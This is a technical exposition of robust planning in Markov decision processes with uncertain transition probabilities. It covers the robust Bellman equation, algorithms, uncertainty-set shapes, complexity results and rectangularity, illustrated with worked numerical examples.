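# Robust planning in Markov decision processes with uncertain parameters

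## Why a plan built on estimated probabilities can fail

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a decision problem that unfolds in steps, where each action changes the situation partly by chance. Planners use MDPs in inventory control, transport, health care and manufacturing. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, also uses them. Computing a plan requires a probability for every possible outcome of every action. These probabilities are usually unknown, so planners estimate them from records or experiments. The ordinary method then treats that single best guess, the *nominal model*, as correct.

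Robust planning starts from a set of models rather than a single estimated one. This *uncertainty set* contains every model the planner considers possible, and the robust plan is the one with the best worst-case result across the set. Whether robust planning is worth the extra effort depends on how much estimation errors harm an ordinary plan. They do more harm than their size suggests because optimising amplifies their effect.

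### The ordinary planning problem

An MDP has a finite set of states $S$ and a finite set of actions $A$. When the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$, the system moves to state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the planner receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$.

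A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history and may randomise, though the simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state. Each run of a policy produces a return,

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

which varies from run to run. The value of a state is the expected return from there, $v^{\pi,P}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[G\mid s_0=s]$. Both superscripts matter, since the same policy generally has a different value under a different $P$.

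For a known $P$, the best policy comes from the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_{a\in A}\sum_{s'\in S}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\, v(s')\bigr].$$

In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, and an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that this equation has exactly one solution. Each time the right-hand side is applied to a guess for $v$, the largest error shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the guesses converge from any starting point. If $P$ is correct, taking a maximising action in each state then gives a policy that does at least as well from every starting state as any other policy, including those that use memory or randomness.

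The problem can arise even with a single decision. Suppose a robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route gives a reward of 10 on arrival and -50 on a crash, while the slow route always gives 6. If the crash probability is $p$, the expected reward of the fast route is $10(1-p)-50p=10-60p$. The robot crashed twice in 50 recorded trips, so the nominal model uses $p=0.04$. This gives the fast route an estimated value of 7.6, and an ordinary planner chooses it. But the fast route is better only if the true $p$ is below 1/15, or about 0.067. Four crashes instead of two would have raised the estimate to 0.08, and the planner would have chosen the slow route.

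### Bad luck and a wrong model

A robot on the fast route can do badly through bad luck, or because $p$ is higher than 0.04. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) calls the corresponding kinds of spread internal variance and parametric variance, and links each to an experiment. For internal variance, one runs the same policy many times from the same state in a perfectly known model and measures how much the returns vary. For parametric variance, one repeatedly gathers a fresh data set, estimates a model from each and measures how much the computed values vary.

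Averaging over many trips reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct a wrong estimate of $p$. If $p$ is 0.04, the return of a single fast trip has a standard deviation of almost 12, but the average over 1,000 trips will almost always be within 1 of 7.6. If $p$ is 0.08, the average settles near 5.2 instead, and more trips only make the shortfall more certain. Fifty trips are too few to reliably prevent this mistake, because a robot with a crash probability of 0.08 will crash at most twice in about 23% of 50-trip records.

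Larger data sets do not remove the problem. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) used a mail-order clothing firm's records, which contained 164 million observations of 1.72 million customers, each covering one mailing period for one customer. Each of the 64 states described how recently a customer had bought, how many items and at what average price, and the action was to mail a catalogue or not. They treated the model estimated from all the data as the truth, split the data into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations, and used each part to estimate the value of the firm's existing mailing policy. The true value, averaged over the states, was 28.54 dollars. The 250 estimates averaged 28.65 dollars, but their standard deviation was 0.97 dollars and their 95% range was 26.59 to 30.49 dollars, so a firm with only one of these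 samples could easily misestimate the policy's value by a dollar.

For a fixed policy, the value is $v=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi$, where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the policy and $r_\pi$ is the vector of expected one-step rewards. If $P_\pi$ is known exactly, errors in the rewards affect the value linearly and cancel on average. Errors in the probabilities pass through a matrix inverse, which can magnify them more as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the catalogue data, with about 1.6 million observations per part, raising $\gamma$ from 0.98 to 0.996 increased the standard deviation from 3.3% to 5.3% of the value, and the average size of the bias from 0.4% to 2.4%.

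In theory, the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of observations of the least-sampled state and action that the policy uses. A huge database can therefore still contain too few observations of that state and action. In practice, the error may fall more slowly. In the 2004 analysis of the same firm, about 25 times as much data cut the relative error from 6.4% to 2.9%, whereas the square-root rule implies a fall to about 1.3%. Mannor and colleagues kept each customer's history whole in that test, so the observations were not independent, which may explain some of the gap.

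### Why the chosen plan looks better than it is

With a fixed policy, the errors in the estimated value fall roughly evenly on both sides of the truth. Choosing the policy by its estimated value favors policies whose errors happen to be positive, so the chosen policy's estimate tends to be too high. Mannor and colleagues illustrate this with one state and two actions, both of which have random rewards with a true mean of zero. From $n$ samples of each action, the planner gets two estimates, each with mean zero and variance $1/n$, and takes the action with the higher one. The expected value of the higher estimate is positive, about $0.56/\sqrt{n}$ if the errors are normal and independent, even though each estimate is right on average.

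The same selection affects the robot, even though only one of its routes needs an estimate. With 50 trips on record, an ordinary planner takes the fast route if there were three crashes or fewer. Suppose the true crash probability is 0.08, so that the fast route is worth 5.2 and the slow one is better. The planner will still take the fast route about 43% of the time, and whenever it does, it overestimates the route's value, putting it at 6.4 or more.

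Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, call this effect the "optimizer's curse", after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. They argue that it does more harm in sequential problems than in one-off choices, because the skewed belief keeps distorting decisions over the whole planning period.

Mannor and colleagues optimised the mailing policy on 1% of the catalogue data, again about 1.6 million observations, and then valued it on the rest. The policy's value on the 1% sample was about 2.10 dollars higher than its value on the rest, a difference of about 6.3% of the true optimum of 33.59 dollars. For comparison, replacing the firm's existing policy with the optimal one would have gained about 5 dollars. When they optimised on 20% of the data, the overstatement fell to 1.6%.

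Valuing the policy on held-out data, as Mannor and colleagues did, removes the overstatement, because the errors in the second sample are unrelated to the choice made on the first. It does not improve the policy itself. The policy from 20% of the data still earned about 0.9% less than the true optimum, a small loss in a problem where a wasted catalogue costs about 65 cents. Mannor and colleagues thought a general remedy unlikely, because the missing information is not in the data. Robust planning cannot supply that information either, but it can change which errors do the most damage to the policy's performance. This matters most where data are scarce and a wrong action does serious harm.

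### Planning for the worst model

Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the uncertainty set. The robust objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Bigr].$$

The inner minimum is the *robust value* of a policy, its expected return under whichever model in the set is worst for it. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest robust value. Different policies may have different worst models, so one cannot in general find a single worst model first and then plan for it in the ordinary way. In papers that use costs instead of rewards, the same objective is written as a min-max. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game between an agent that chooses actions and an adversary, "nature", that chooses the probabilities. The adversary is a device for calculation, and one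 can use it without believing that crash probabilities respond to route plans.

In the robot example, let $\bar p$ be the largest crash probability in the set. The fast route has robust value $10-60\bar p$, and the slow route has robust value 6 whatever $\bar p$ is. If the planner allows for crash probabilities up to 0.10, the fast route's robust value is 4, so the robot takes the slow route even though the best estimate is still 0.04. If $\bar p$ is below 1/15, the robust plan and the ordinary plan are the same. The choice of route therefore depends on how the planner derives $\bar p$ from two crashes in 50 trips. Problems with many steps need a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, which works if the set has a suitable shape.

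A Bayesian planner handles the same ignorance by putting a probability distribution on the models, updating it with the data, and maximising expected return averaged over all the models. If every crash probability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, two crashes in 50 trips give a mean crash probability of 3/52, about 0.058. The fast route is then worth about 6.5 on average, so the Bayesian robot takes it. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, object that this approach requires perfect knowledge of the whole prior distribution, which makes it hard to apply in practice. The objection is fair, but robust planning also requires someone to judge where the set ends, and moving $\bar p$ from 0.06 to 0.07 reverses the robot's decision. A robust planner avoids only having to weigh the models inside the set against each other,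 and as a result a barely credible model can determine the plan.

A planner can also be averse to chance within a single model. Suppose the planner knows that $p$ is exactly 0.04. A robust planner then has nothing to guard against and takes the fast route, although 4 trips in 100 end with a loss of 50. A risk-averse planner cares about that variation. If it judges a route by the average of its worst 5% of trips, the fast route scores −38 and the robot goes slow. Which attitude makes sense depends partly on whether results add up over many runs. Mannor and colleagues note that a firm with many customers averages out the internal variance, whereas the owner of a single financial portfolio remains exposed to it. A fleet of cheap delivery robots is more like the firm, and a single irreplaceable robot is more like the portfolio.

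Cautious and ordinary plans can be compared on safety and efficiency. *Safety* means either worst-case return or the frequency of failures such as crashes, and *efficiency* means mean return on the true system. If $p$ is 0.04, the nominal model is right and the slow route is safer, but the fast route is more efficient by 1.6 per trip, which is the loss from planning cautiously. If $p$ is 0.08, the slow route is better on both measures. A plan can also be safe by one definition of safety but not the other. Worst-case return is computed over a set of models and guarantees nothing if the true model lies outside that set, whereas crash frequency is measured by running the system. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) gives evidence of safety in the worst-case sense. It reports that in a path-planning problem the robust policy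 had a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary optimum, even when the level of uncertainty was only crudely guessed.

The idea is much older than that paper. Silver (1963) studied the subject in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated both the max-min and Bayesian objectives, and used the max-min policy and its optimistic counterpart to bound the Bayesian return from below and above. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, computed max-min policies for sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Nilim and El Ghaoui later criticised sets of this type as computationally demanding and often a poor representation of statistical uncertainty,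 which leads to overly conservative policies. Ou and Bi date the modern form of the theory to 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui extended dynamic programming to the worst case. Both papers relied on *rectangularity*, the assumption that the worst model can be chosen independently for each state, or for each state and action. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the robust version takes almost no more computation than the ordinary one when the sets are built from likelihood or entropy bounds.

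## Dynamic programming against the worst model

Comparing every policy under every model in the uncertainty set is impossible in all but the smallest problems. With 10 actions in each of 20 states, there are $10^{20}$ ways to assign one fixed action to each state, and the uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many models. Dynamic programming replaces this search with a one-step lookahead calculation. This is simplest when each state-action pair has its own set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible next-state probabilities, which is the stricter form of rectangularity, and needs more care when the uncertainty set couples states or actions.

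### The robust Bellman equation

With separate sets, the robust version of the Bellman equation is

$$v(s)=\max_{a\in A}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'\in S}p(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr].$$

The minimum is the only change from the ordinary equation. A *robust backup* evaluates the right-hand side for one state, using the current guess for $v$. We write $Tv$ for the result of backing up every state once, and we assume each set is closed, so that a worst distribution exists.

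The equation has exactly one solution, and the proof is short. Take two guesses $v$ and $w$ that differ by at most $\delta$ in any state. For any action and any probabilities $p$, replacing $w$ with $v$ changes the average by at most $\gamma\delta$, because the probabilities sum to one:

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\,[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')]\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,[r(s,a,s')+\gamma w(s')]+\gamma\delta .$$

This holds for every $p$ in the set, so it still holds after taking the minimum over $p$ on both sides, and then the maximum over $a$. Therefore $Tv(s)\le Tw(s)+\gamma\delta$. Swapping $v$ and $w$ gives the opposite inequality, and together they give

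$$\|Tv-Tw\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|v-w\|_\infty ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any state. So $T$ is a contraction, and repeated backups converge to a single solution $v^*$, as in the ordinary case. Grand-Clément proves the result this way and points out that the argument does not need rectangularity.

We next use rectangularity to show that $v^*$ is the best robust value any policy can achieve. Let $\pi^*$ take a maximising action in each state, and let $P^*$ collect the worst probabilities for every state and action, both computed at $v^*$. Because the sets are separate, $P^*$ is one of the allowed models.

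Under $\pi^*$, every allowed $p$ gives a one-step average of at least $v^*(s)$. Applying this bound repeatedly shows that the discounted rewards of the first $n$ steps, plus $\gamma^n v^*(s_n)$, have an expected total of at least $v^*(s)$. The last term vanishes as $n$ grows, so $\pi^*$ earns at least $v^*$ under every allowed model. Under $P^*$, $v^*$ solves the ordinary Bellman equation, so no policy, even one that uses memory or randomises, earns more than $v^*$ under that model. Hence no policy has a higher robust value than $\pi^*$, which is stationary and deterministic (it assigns one fixed action to each state).

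The proof also shows that nature gains nothing by changing the probabilities from one visit to the next, because the lower bound for $\pi^*$ holds even if $p$ changes at every step. Suilen and colleagues credit this result to Iyengar. The planner cannot use $P^*$ as a shortcut, because finding it requires $v^*$.

### Robust value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration starts from any guess of the values, such as zero everywhere, and applies $T$ repeatedly. In each sweep, the planner finds the worst probabilities for every state and action given the current values, averages the successor values under them, and keeps the highest result in each state. After $n$ sweeps, the error is at most $\gamma^n$ times the initial error. To cut the error by a factor of 1,000, 66 sweeps are enough when $\gamma=0.9$ and 688 when $\gamma=0.99$.

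The contraction also gives a stopping rule. If a sweep changes no value by more than $\eta$, the new values are within $\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$ of $v^*$. At $\gamma=0.99$, even a last change of 0.01 allows an error of about 1. Once the values are accurate enough, the planner's policy is to take the maximising action in each state.

Policy iteration works on policies directly:

1. Choose a starting policy with one fixed action per state.
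2. Compute its robust value $v^\pi$ in every state.
3. Back up every action at $v^\pi$, using the worst probabilities for each.
4. Switch to the best action in each state. If no switch improves on the current action, stop; otherwise return to step 2.

In an ordinary MDP, step 2 is a single system of linear equations, but here it is a decision problem, which Grand-Clément calls an adversarial MDP. The agent's actions are fixed, and nature chooses $p$ from $\mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))$ to minimize the return. The planner can solve this problem by repeated backups or by policy iteration for nature, which fixes one distribution per state, solves the linear equations for the resulting values, finds the worst distributions for those values, and repeats until nothing changes.

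Each switch in step 4 gives a policy at least as good in every state, and the distance to $v^*$ shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use this to bound the number of policy updates. Let $m$ be the number of state-action pairs and $T_\gamma$ the smallest whole number $k\ge 1$ with $\gamma^k<(1-\gamma)/2$. A suboptimal policy uses at least one action that falls short of the best. After $T_\gamma$ updates, the values are so close to $v^*$ that no later policy can use the one that falls furthest short. Every $T_\gamma$ updates therefore eliminate at least one action, so the algorithm stops after at most $(m-|S|)\,T_\gamma$ updates. For $\gamma=0.9$, $T_\gamma$ is 29, so a problem with 100 states and 5 actions in each needs at most 11,600 updates.

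That number is an upper bound and is little guide to which method is faster in practice. For ordinary MDPs, tests have favoured value iteration. For robust MDPs, Suilen and colleagues report that policy iteration seems to be the preferred method. The argument is that it solves fewer minimisation problems, because evaluating a policy requires finding the worst probabilities for only one action per state. They add that they know of no extensive experiment confirming this.

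### Finding the worst probabilities

In each robust backup, the planner must minimise $\sum_{s'} p(s')z(s')$ over the distributions $p$ in the uncertainty set, where $z(s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$ is the value of reaching successor $s'$. The difficulty of this small optimisation problem depends on the set's shape.

According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), an ordinary sweep takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations when any state can follow any other. For sets that tie together the actions in a state, the paper estimates that a robust sweep with a general-purpose interior-point solver takes on the order of $|A|^3|S|^3$ operations in practice. With 100 states and 10 actions, and ignoring constants, the robust sweep takes a billion operations instead of 100,000. Methods designed for a particular kind of set remove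 most of this difference.

Suppose an action can lead to three successor states with values 10, 4 and 0, and nominal probabilities $\hat p$ of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ordinary backup gives $0.6\times10+0.3\times4+0.1\times0=7.2$.

An **L1 ball** of radius $d$ contains every distribution with $\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le d$. Moving probability $x$ from one successor to another changes two terms by $x$ each, so nature can move at most $d/2$ in total, an amount called the total variation distance. The most damaging move takes probability from the best successor and gives it to the worst. With $d=0.4$, nature moves 0.2, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the value falls to $4+1.2+0=5.2$. The loss of 2 is the amount moved times the gap between the best and worst values, $0.2\times10$. If the best successor runs out of probability, nature takes from the next best. With $d=1.4$, nature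 moves 0.7, the probabilities become 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the value falls to 0.8.

With probability intervals, each successor has its own lower and upper limit. The planner sorts the successors from worst to best and gives each its lower limit. It then adds the remaining probability in that order, raising each successor to its upper limit until none is left. If each probability in the example may be off by 0.2, the lower limits are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, leaving 0.5 to distribute. The worst successor gets 0.3 and the middle one gets the remaining 0.2, so the result is again 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

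The agreement with the L1 ball is specific to this example. If ten successors each have nominal probability 0.1, intervals of ±0.02 allow nature to lower five of them and raise the other five, moving a total probability of 0.1, while an L1 radius of 0.04 allows it to move only 0.02. Limits on individual probabilities can permit a large total error when there are many successors.

**Kullback–Leibler balls.** Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures distance by probability ratios instead of differences. The set contains every $p$ with $\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\bigl(p(s')/\hat p(s')\bigr)\le\beta$. Ou and Bi describe it as the most prevalent member of a family called $\phi$-divergences, which measure distance by averaging a function of the ratio $p/\hat p$. To find the worst case, attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint and minimise

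$$\sum_{s'}p(s')z(s')+\lambda\Bigl(\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}-\beta\Bigr).$$

For a given $\lambda>0$, the minimising distribution is proportional to $\hat p(s')\,e^{-z(s')/\lambda}$, so valuable successors lose weight and poor ones gain it. Substituting this back leaves a problem in one variable, however many successors there are:

$$\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')z(s')=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{-\lambda\beta-\lambda\ln\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-z(s')/\lambda}\Bigr\}.$$

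At $\lambda=0$ the expression is defined as its limit, the value of the worst successor with positive nominal probability. The expression is concave in $\lambda$, so the planner can find its maximum by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. With $\beta=0.1$, the best $\lambda$ in the example is about 8.6 and the value falls to 5.52. *Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* (2022) also uses bisection, for the harder case in which the actions in a state share one radius. That method needs on the order of $\log(R/\epsilon)$ rounds per state for accuracy $\epsilon$, where $R$ is a bound on the values.

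The L1 and KL distances treat unseen outcomes differently. Suppose the action could also lead to a state worth −100, but its nominal probability is zero. The L1 ball of radius 0.4 moves 0.2 of probability there, and the backup falls to −14.8 unless the planner excludes that state from the set. A KL ball keeps the state's probability at zero, because any positive value would make the divergence infinite. This is sensible if the planner knows which outcomes are possible, but dangerous if the records are missing one.

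A **chi-squared ball** contains every $p$ with $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-\hat p(s'))^2/\hat p(s')\le\beta$. As long as no probability reaches zero, the worst value is the nominal mean minus $\sqrt\beta$ times the standard deviation of the successor values. That standard deviation is 3.6 in the example, so $\beta=0.25$ gives $7.2-0.5\times3.6=5.4$. The same formula holds approximately for a small KL ball, with $\sqrt{2\beta}$ in place of $\sqrt\beta$.

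**Wasserstein balls.** The Wasserstein distance measures both how much probability is moved and how far, which suits problems where states have positions. Suppose the three successors lie in a row, one unit apart, and the budget is 0.4. Moving probability from the best successor to the middle one lowers the value by 6 per unit of distance, whereas moving it to the worst lowers the value by only 5 per unit. Nature therefore moves 0.4 to the middle, and the value falls to 4.8. In general, the planner solves a linear program whose variables are the amounts moved between each pair of successors.

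The table gives the worst distribution for each set and the order of the computation time for one action with $k$ successors. The radii are on different scales, so the values cannot be used to rank the sets by caution.

| Set | Worst probabilities | Value | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary backup) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 7.20 | $k$ |
| L1, radius 0.4 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 5.20 | $k\log k$ with sorting; $k$ with selection |
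| Intervals, ±0.2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 5.20 | $k\log k$ with sorting; $k$ with selection |
| KL, radius 0.1 | 0.39, 0.40, 0.21 | 5.52 | $k$ for each trial value of $\lambda$ |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.25 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.20 | 5.40 | $k$; $k\log k$ if a probability reaches zero |
| Wasserstein, budget 0.4 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 4.80 | linear program with $k^2$ variables |

"Selection" means finding, without sorting the whole list, the point at which the probability to be moved runs out. Choosing the radius is a statistical problem that depends on the data behind the estimate.

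### How small errors compound

A small error in the transition probabilities can affect a whole plan much more than a single backup, because the error recurs at every step. Suppose a task needs 20 successful steps in a row, and each fails with a nominal probability of 0.02. The chance of finishing is $0.98^{20}$, or about 0.67. An L1 radius of 0.06 allows the failure probability to rise to 0.05. The success rate of one step then drops only from 0.98 to 0.95, but the chance of finishing drops to $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. Robust value iteration computes this figure by multiplying by 0.95 in each of 20 backups.

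A similar calculation limits the damage in discounted problems. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worth $z(s')$ of any successor lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an L1 radius of $d$ lowers a single backup by at most $(d/2)/(1-\gamma)$. Over a whole run, the robust value of a policy is at most

$$\frac{d}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

below its nominal value. For $d=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.9$, that is 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. For $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, which guarantees nothing. Real losses can be far smaller, but a radius that looks harmless over one step can dominate a long plan.

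### Nature as a second player

The maximum and minimum in the robust backup correspond to alternating moves in a turn-based stochastic game. In state $s$, the agent chooses an action $a$, and the game moves to an added position labelled $(s,a)$. Nature then chooses a distribution from $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, and the next state is drawn from it. The game's value in each original state equals the robust value, provided discounting applies once per pair of moves.

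If linear inequalities define the set, nature can be restricted to the set's corner points, because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner. The game is then finite but can still be very large. Suppose an action has 20 possible successors, each with a nominal probability of 0.05 that may be off by up to 0.01. Every corner has ten probabilities at their upper limit and ten at their lower limit, so this one action has 184,756 corners. The sorting method finds the worst corner without enumerating them all.

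Conversely, Zhong and Ye turn any turn-based stochastic game into a robust MDP. They give each of the opponent's states a single action, whose uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of the opponent's moves. Robust planning is therefore at least as hard as solving these games, and recent work on its complexity covers both problems.

The strongest results hold for a fixed discount factor. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for uncertainty sets that limit the largest error in any single probability. This means that the number of arithmetic operations grows polynomially with the size of the model, however many digits the input numbers have. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) covers all sets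 defined by linear inequalities. Its method evaluates each policy exactly with a linear program, which gives a polynomial time bound but not a strongly polynomial one. Zhong and Ye then obtained strongly polynomial bounds for L1, interval and Wasserstein sets. For L1 balls, the total is of order $(m-|S|+1)(|S|^4+m|S|)$.

These bounds worsen as $\gamma$ approaches 1, since $T_\gamma$ grows slightly faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$. Ordinary MDPs don't have this problem because a compact linear program solves them for any discount factor. Zhong and Ye show that an equally compact and exact program for robust MDPs, with $\gamma$ as part of the input, would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, whose existence is a long-standing open problem.

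### A solver that never builds the game

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2025) uses the game equivalence to build a general solver. An earlier solver based on the same equivalence wrote out the whole game, including every corner of every set. The new solver keeps only the original states and finds nature's best reply during each backup, with methods like those above. It accepts probability intervals, general linear inequalities, and L1, L2 and L∞ balls. An L2 ball limits the straight-line distance between distributions and has no corners to list.

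The solver mainly handles undiscounted objectives, such as total reward, the expected cost of reaching a goal, and long-run average reward. Without discounting, backups are no longer contractions, and small changes between sweeps do not show that the values are accurate. The solver therefore computes a lower and an upper bound for every state and stops only when the two are close enough, which meant within $10^{-6}$ in the published tests. If it is interrupted early, the bounds are still valid. For discounted problems with rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the extended version of the paper (2024) computes a lower bound from the rewards through step $i$ and adds $\gamma^{i+1}r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the most that later rewards can contribute, to get the upper bound.

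Without discounting, an upper bound may never fall to the true value. If the agent can leave a state for a reward of 1 or stay for nothing, the state's true value is 1. But if the initial upper bound is 5, each backup values staying at 5, so the bound never falls. Meggendorfer and colleagues solve this by merging the states in each such loop into one and deleting the option to stay.

Merging is valid if all distributions in a set give positive probability to the same successors, a condition called constant support. Without it, a worst model may not exist. Suppose a process moves to a costly state with probability $p$ and a free one with probability $p^2$, and otherwise stays where it is, with $p$ allowed to be zero. It ends in the costly state with probability $1/(1+p)$, which approaches 1 as $p$ shrinks, but at $p=0$ it never leaves its starting state. The extended version states that KL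 balls always satisfy constant support. With the divergence as defined above, that is true only for small radii, because once $\beta$ reaches $-\ln(1-q)$, the ball contains a distribution that gives zero probability to a successor with nominal probability $q$. For $q=0.1$, this happens at a radius of about 0.105. When sets defined by linear inequalities violate constant support, the solver's guarantee covers some objectives but not long-run average reward.

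Meggendorfer and colleagues tested a Java prototype on a standard computer with 16 GB of memory. The prototype solved a 15-by-15 grid problem with average reward in 2 seconds, while the solver that builds the game had not finished after 15 minutes. On a 100-state model with a different kind of uncertainty, the prototype took less than a second and the older software ran out of memory. Part of the advantage may come from the programming language, since the older software was written in Python. One of the older methods was just as fast as the prototype on the two smallest models.

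PRISM, an established program for checking probabilistic models, offers a more even comparison. It supports interval MDPs, and for total reward it also uses value iteration, but it stops when the values change little from one sweep to the next. That rule can end the calculation too early. On the models in the tests the two programs agreed, with these solving times in seconds:

| Model | States | New solver | PRISM |
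|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 | 111 |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 | 25 |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 | 68 |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 | 40 |

With the guarantee, the solver thus takes at most about twice as long as PRISM on these four models, even though it updates two bounds instead of one. It also solved larger standard models with norm balls around the probabilities, which no competing tool could handle. One with 668,836 states took 45 seconds, and one with 1,460,287 states took 32 seconds, excluding the time to build the models.

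## When worst cases can be chosen state by state

A robust backup finds the worst probabilities for one state at a time. The result is the true robust value only if those separate choices together form one allowed model. When a single unknown quantity affects several states, they may not, and the result is then based on a model that the planner has already ruled out.

### Two forms of rectangularity

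The robust Bellman equation used a separate set for each state and action. An uncertainty set built this way is *state-action rectangular*:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s\in S,\;a\in A}\mathcal P(s,a).$$

Nature can then choose any distribution in $\mathcal P(s,a)$ for one pair, whatever it chooses for the others. A *state-rectangular* set is a product over states only,

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s\in S}\mathcal P(s),$$

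where each member of $\mathcal P(s)$ gives the next-state probabilities for every action in $s$. Nature still treats the states separately, but its choice for one action can restrict its choice for another action in the same state. Papers usually write "(s,a)-rectangular" and "s-rectangular". Every state-action rectangular set is also state-rectangular.

Suppose a drone must fly past several obstacles in an unknown crosswind and can pass each one on the left or the right. With a state-action rectangular set, the worst case can have the wind blowing towards the obstacle whichever side the drone chooses. A state-rectangular set can require the wind at each obstacle to be the same for both choices, so a wind that pushes the drone towards the obstacle on one side would push it away on the other. The wind can still reverse between obstacles, and ruling that out requires a non-rectangular set.

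Grand-Clément gives a simple test for state-rectangularity. A set of models is state-rectangular exactly when it contains every model that uses one member's probabilities in some states and another member's in the rest.

### Why randomising can help

Some policy with one fixed action per state is optimal when the sets are state-action rectangular, but with state-rectangular sets the planner may do better by choosing actions at random. Grand-Clément shows the benefit of randomizing with an example that has a start state, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. Both of the latter states lead straight back to the start. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and to the bad one otherwise, while action 2 does the reverse. The planner knows only that $p$ lies between 0 and 1.

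If the planner takes action 1 with probability $x$ at every visit, the expected return is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,\bigl[xp+(1-x)(1-p)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the chance of reaching the good state on each visit. The fraction is the return from reaching it every time, which is 4.74 at $\gamma=0.9$. The worst $p$ reduces the bracket to the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$:

| Chance of action 1 | Guarantee if both actions share $p$ | Guarantee if nature picks $p$ separately for each action |
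|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 0 |

No policy, including one with memory, can guarantee more than the even mix does, because at $p=1/2$ the two actions are identical and every policy earns 2.37. If nature can choose $p$ separately for each action, it sends both actions to the bad state, so randomising does not help.

The difference lies in the order of moves. Under state-action rectangularity, nature in effect sees the action before it chooses the probabilities. Under state-rectangularity it knows the planner's mix but must commit before the draw, as in rock-paper-scissors. The robust backup therefore maximises over mixes, with $d(a)$ the probability of action $a$:

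$$v(s)=\max_{d}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s)}\ \sum_{a}d(a)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

Grand-Clément proves that if the set is closed and convex, meaning it contains every average of two of its members, the solution gives an optimal policy that uses the same mix of actions each time it visits a given state.

Such a policy can be awkward in practice. In health care, for example, a doctor would have to explain why a random draw decided a patient's treatment. The mix can also be an irrational number, which algorithms approximate. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, the best probability for the first action is $\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73.

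### Faster backups for state-rectangular sets

Each backup is harder to compute than in the state-action case, because nature must divide the perturbation among the actions. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) solved this problem with general-purpose solvers, which is practical only for small models. Kumar, Wang and colleagues later derived explicit backup formulas in *Efficient Value Iteration for s-rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

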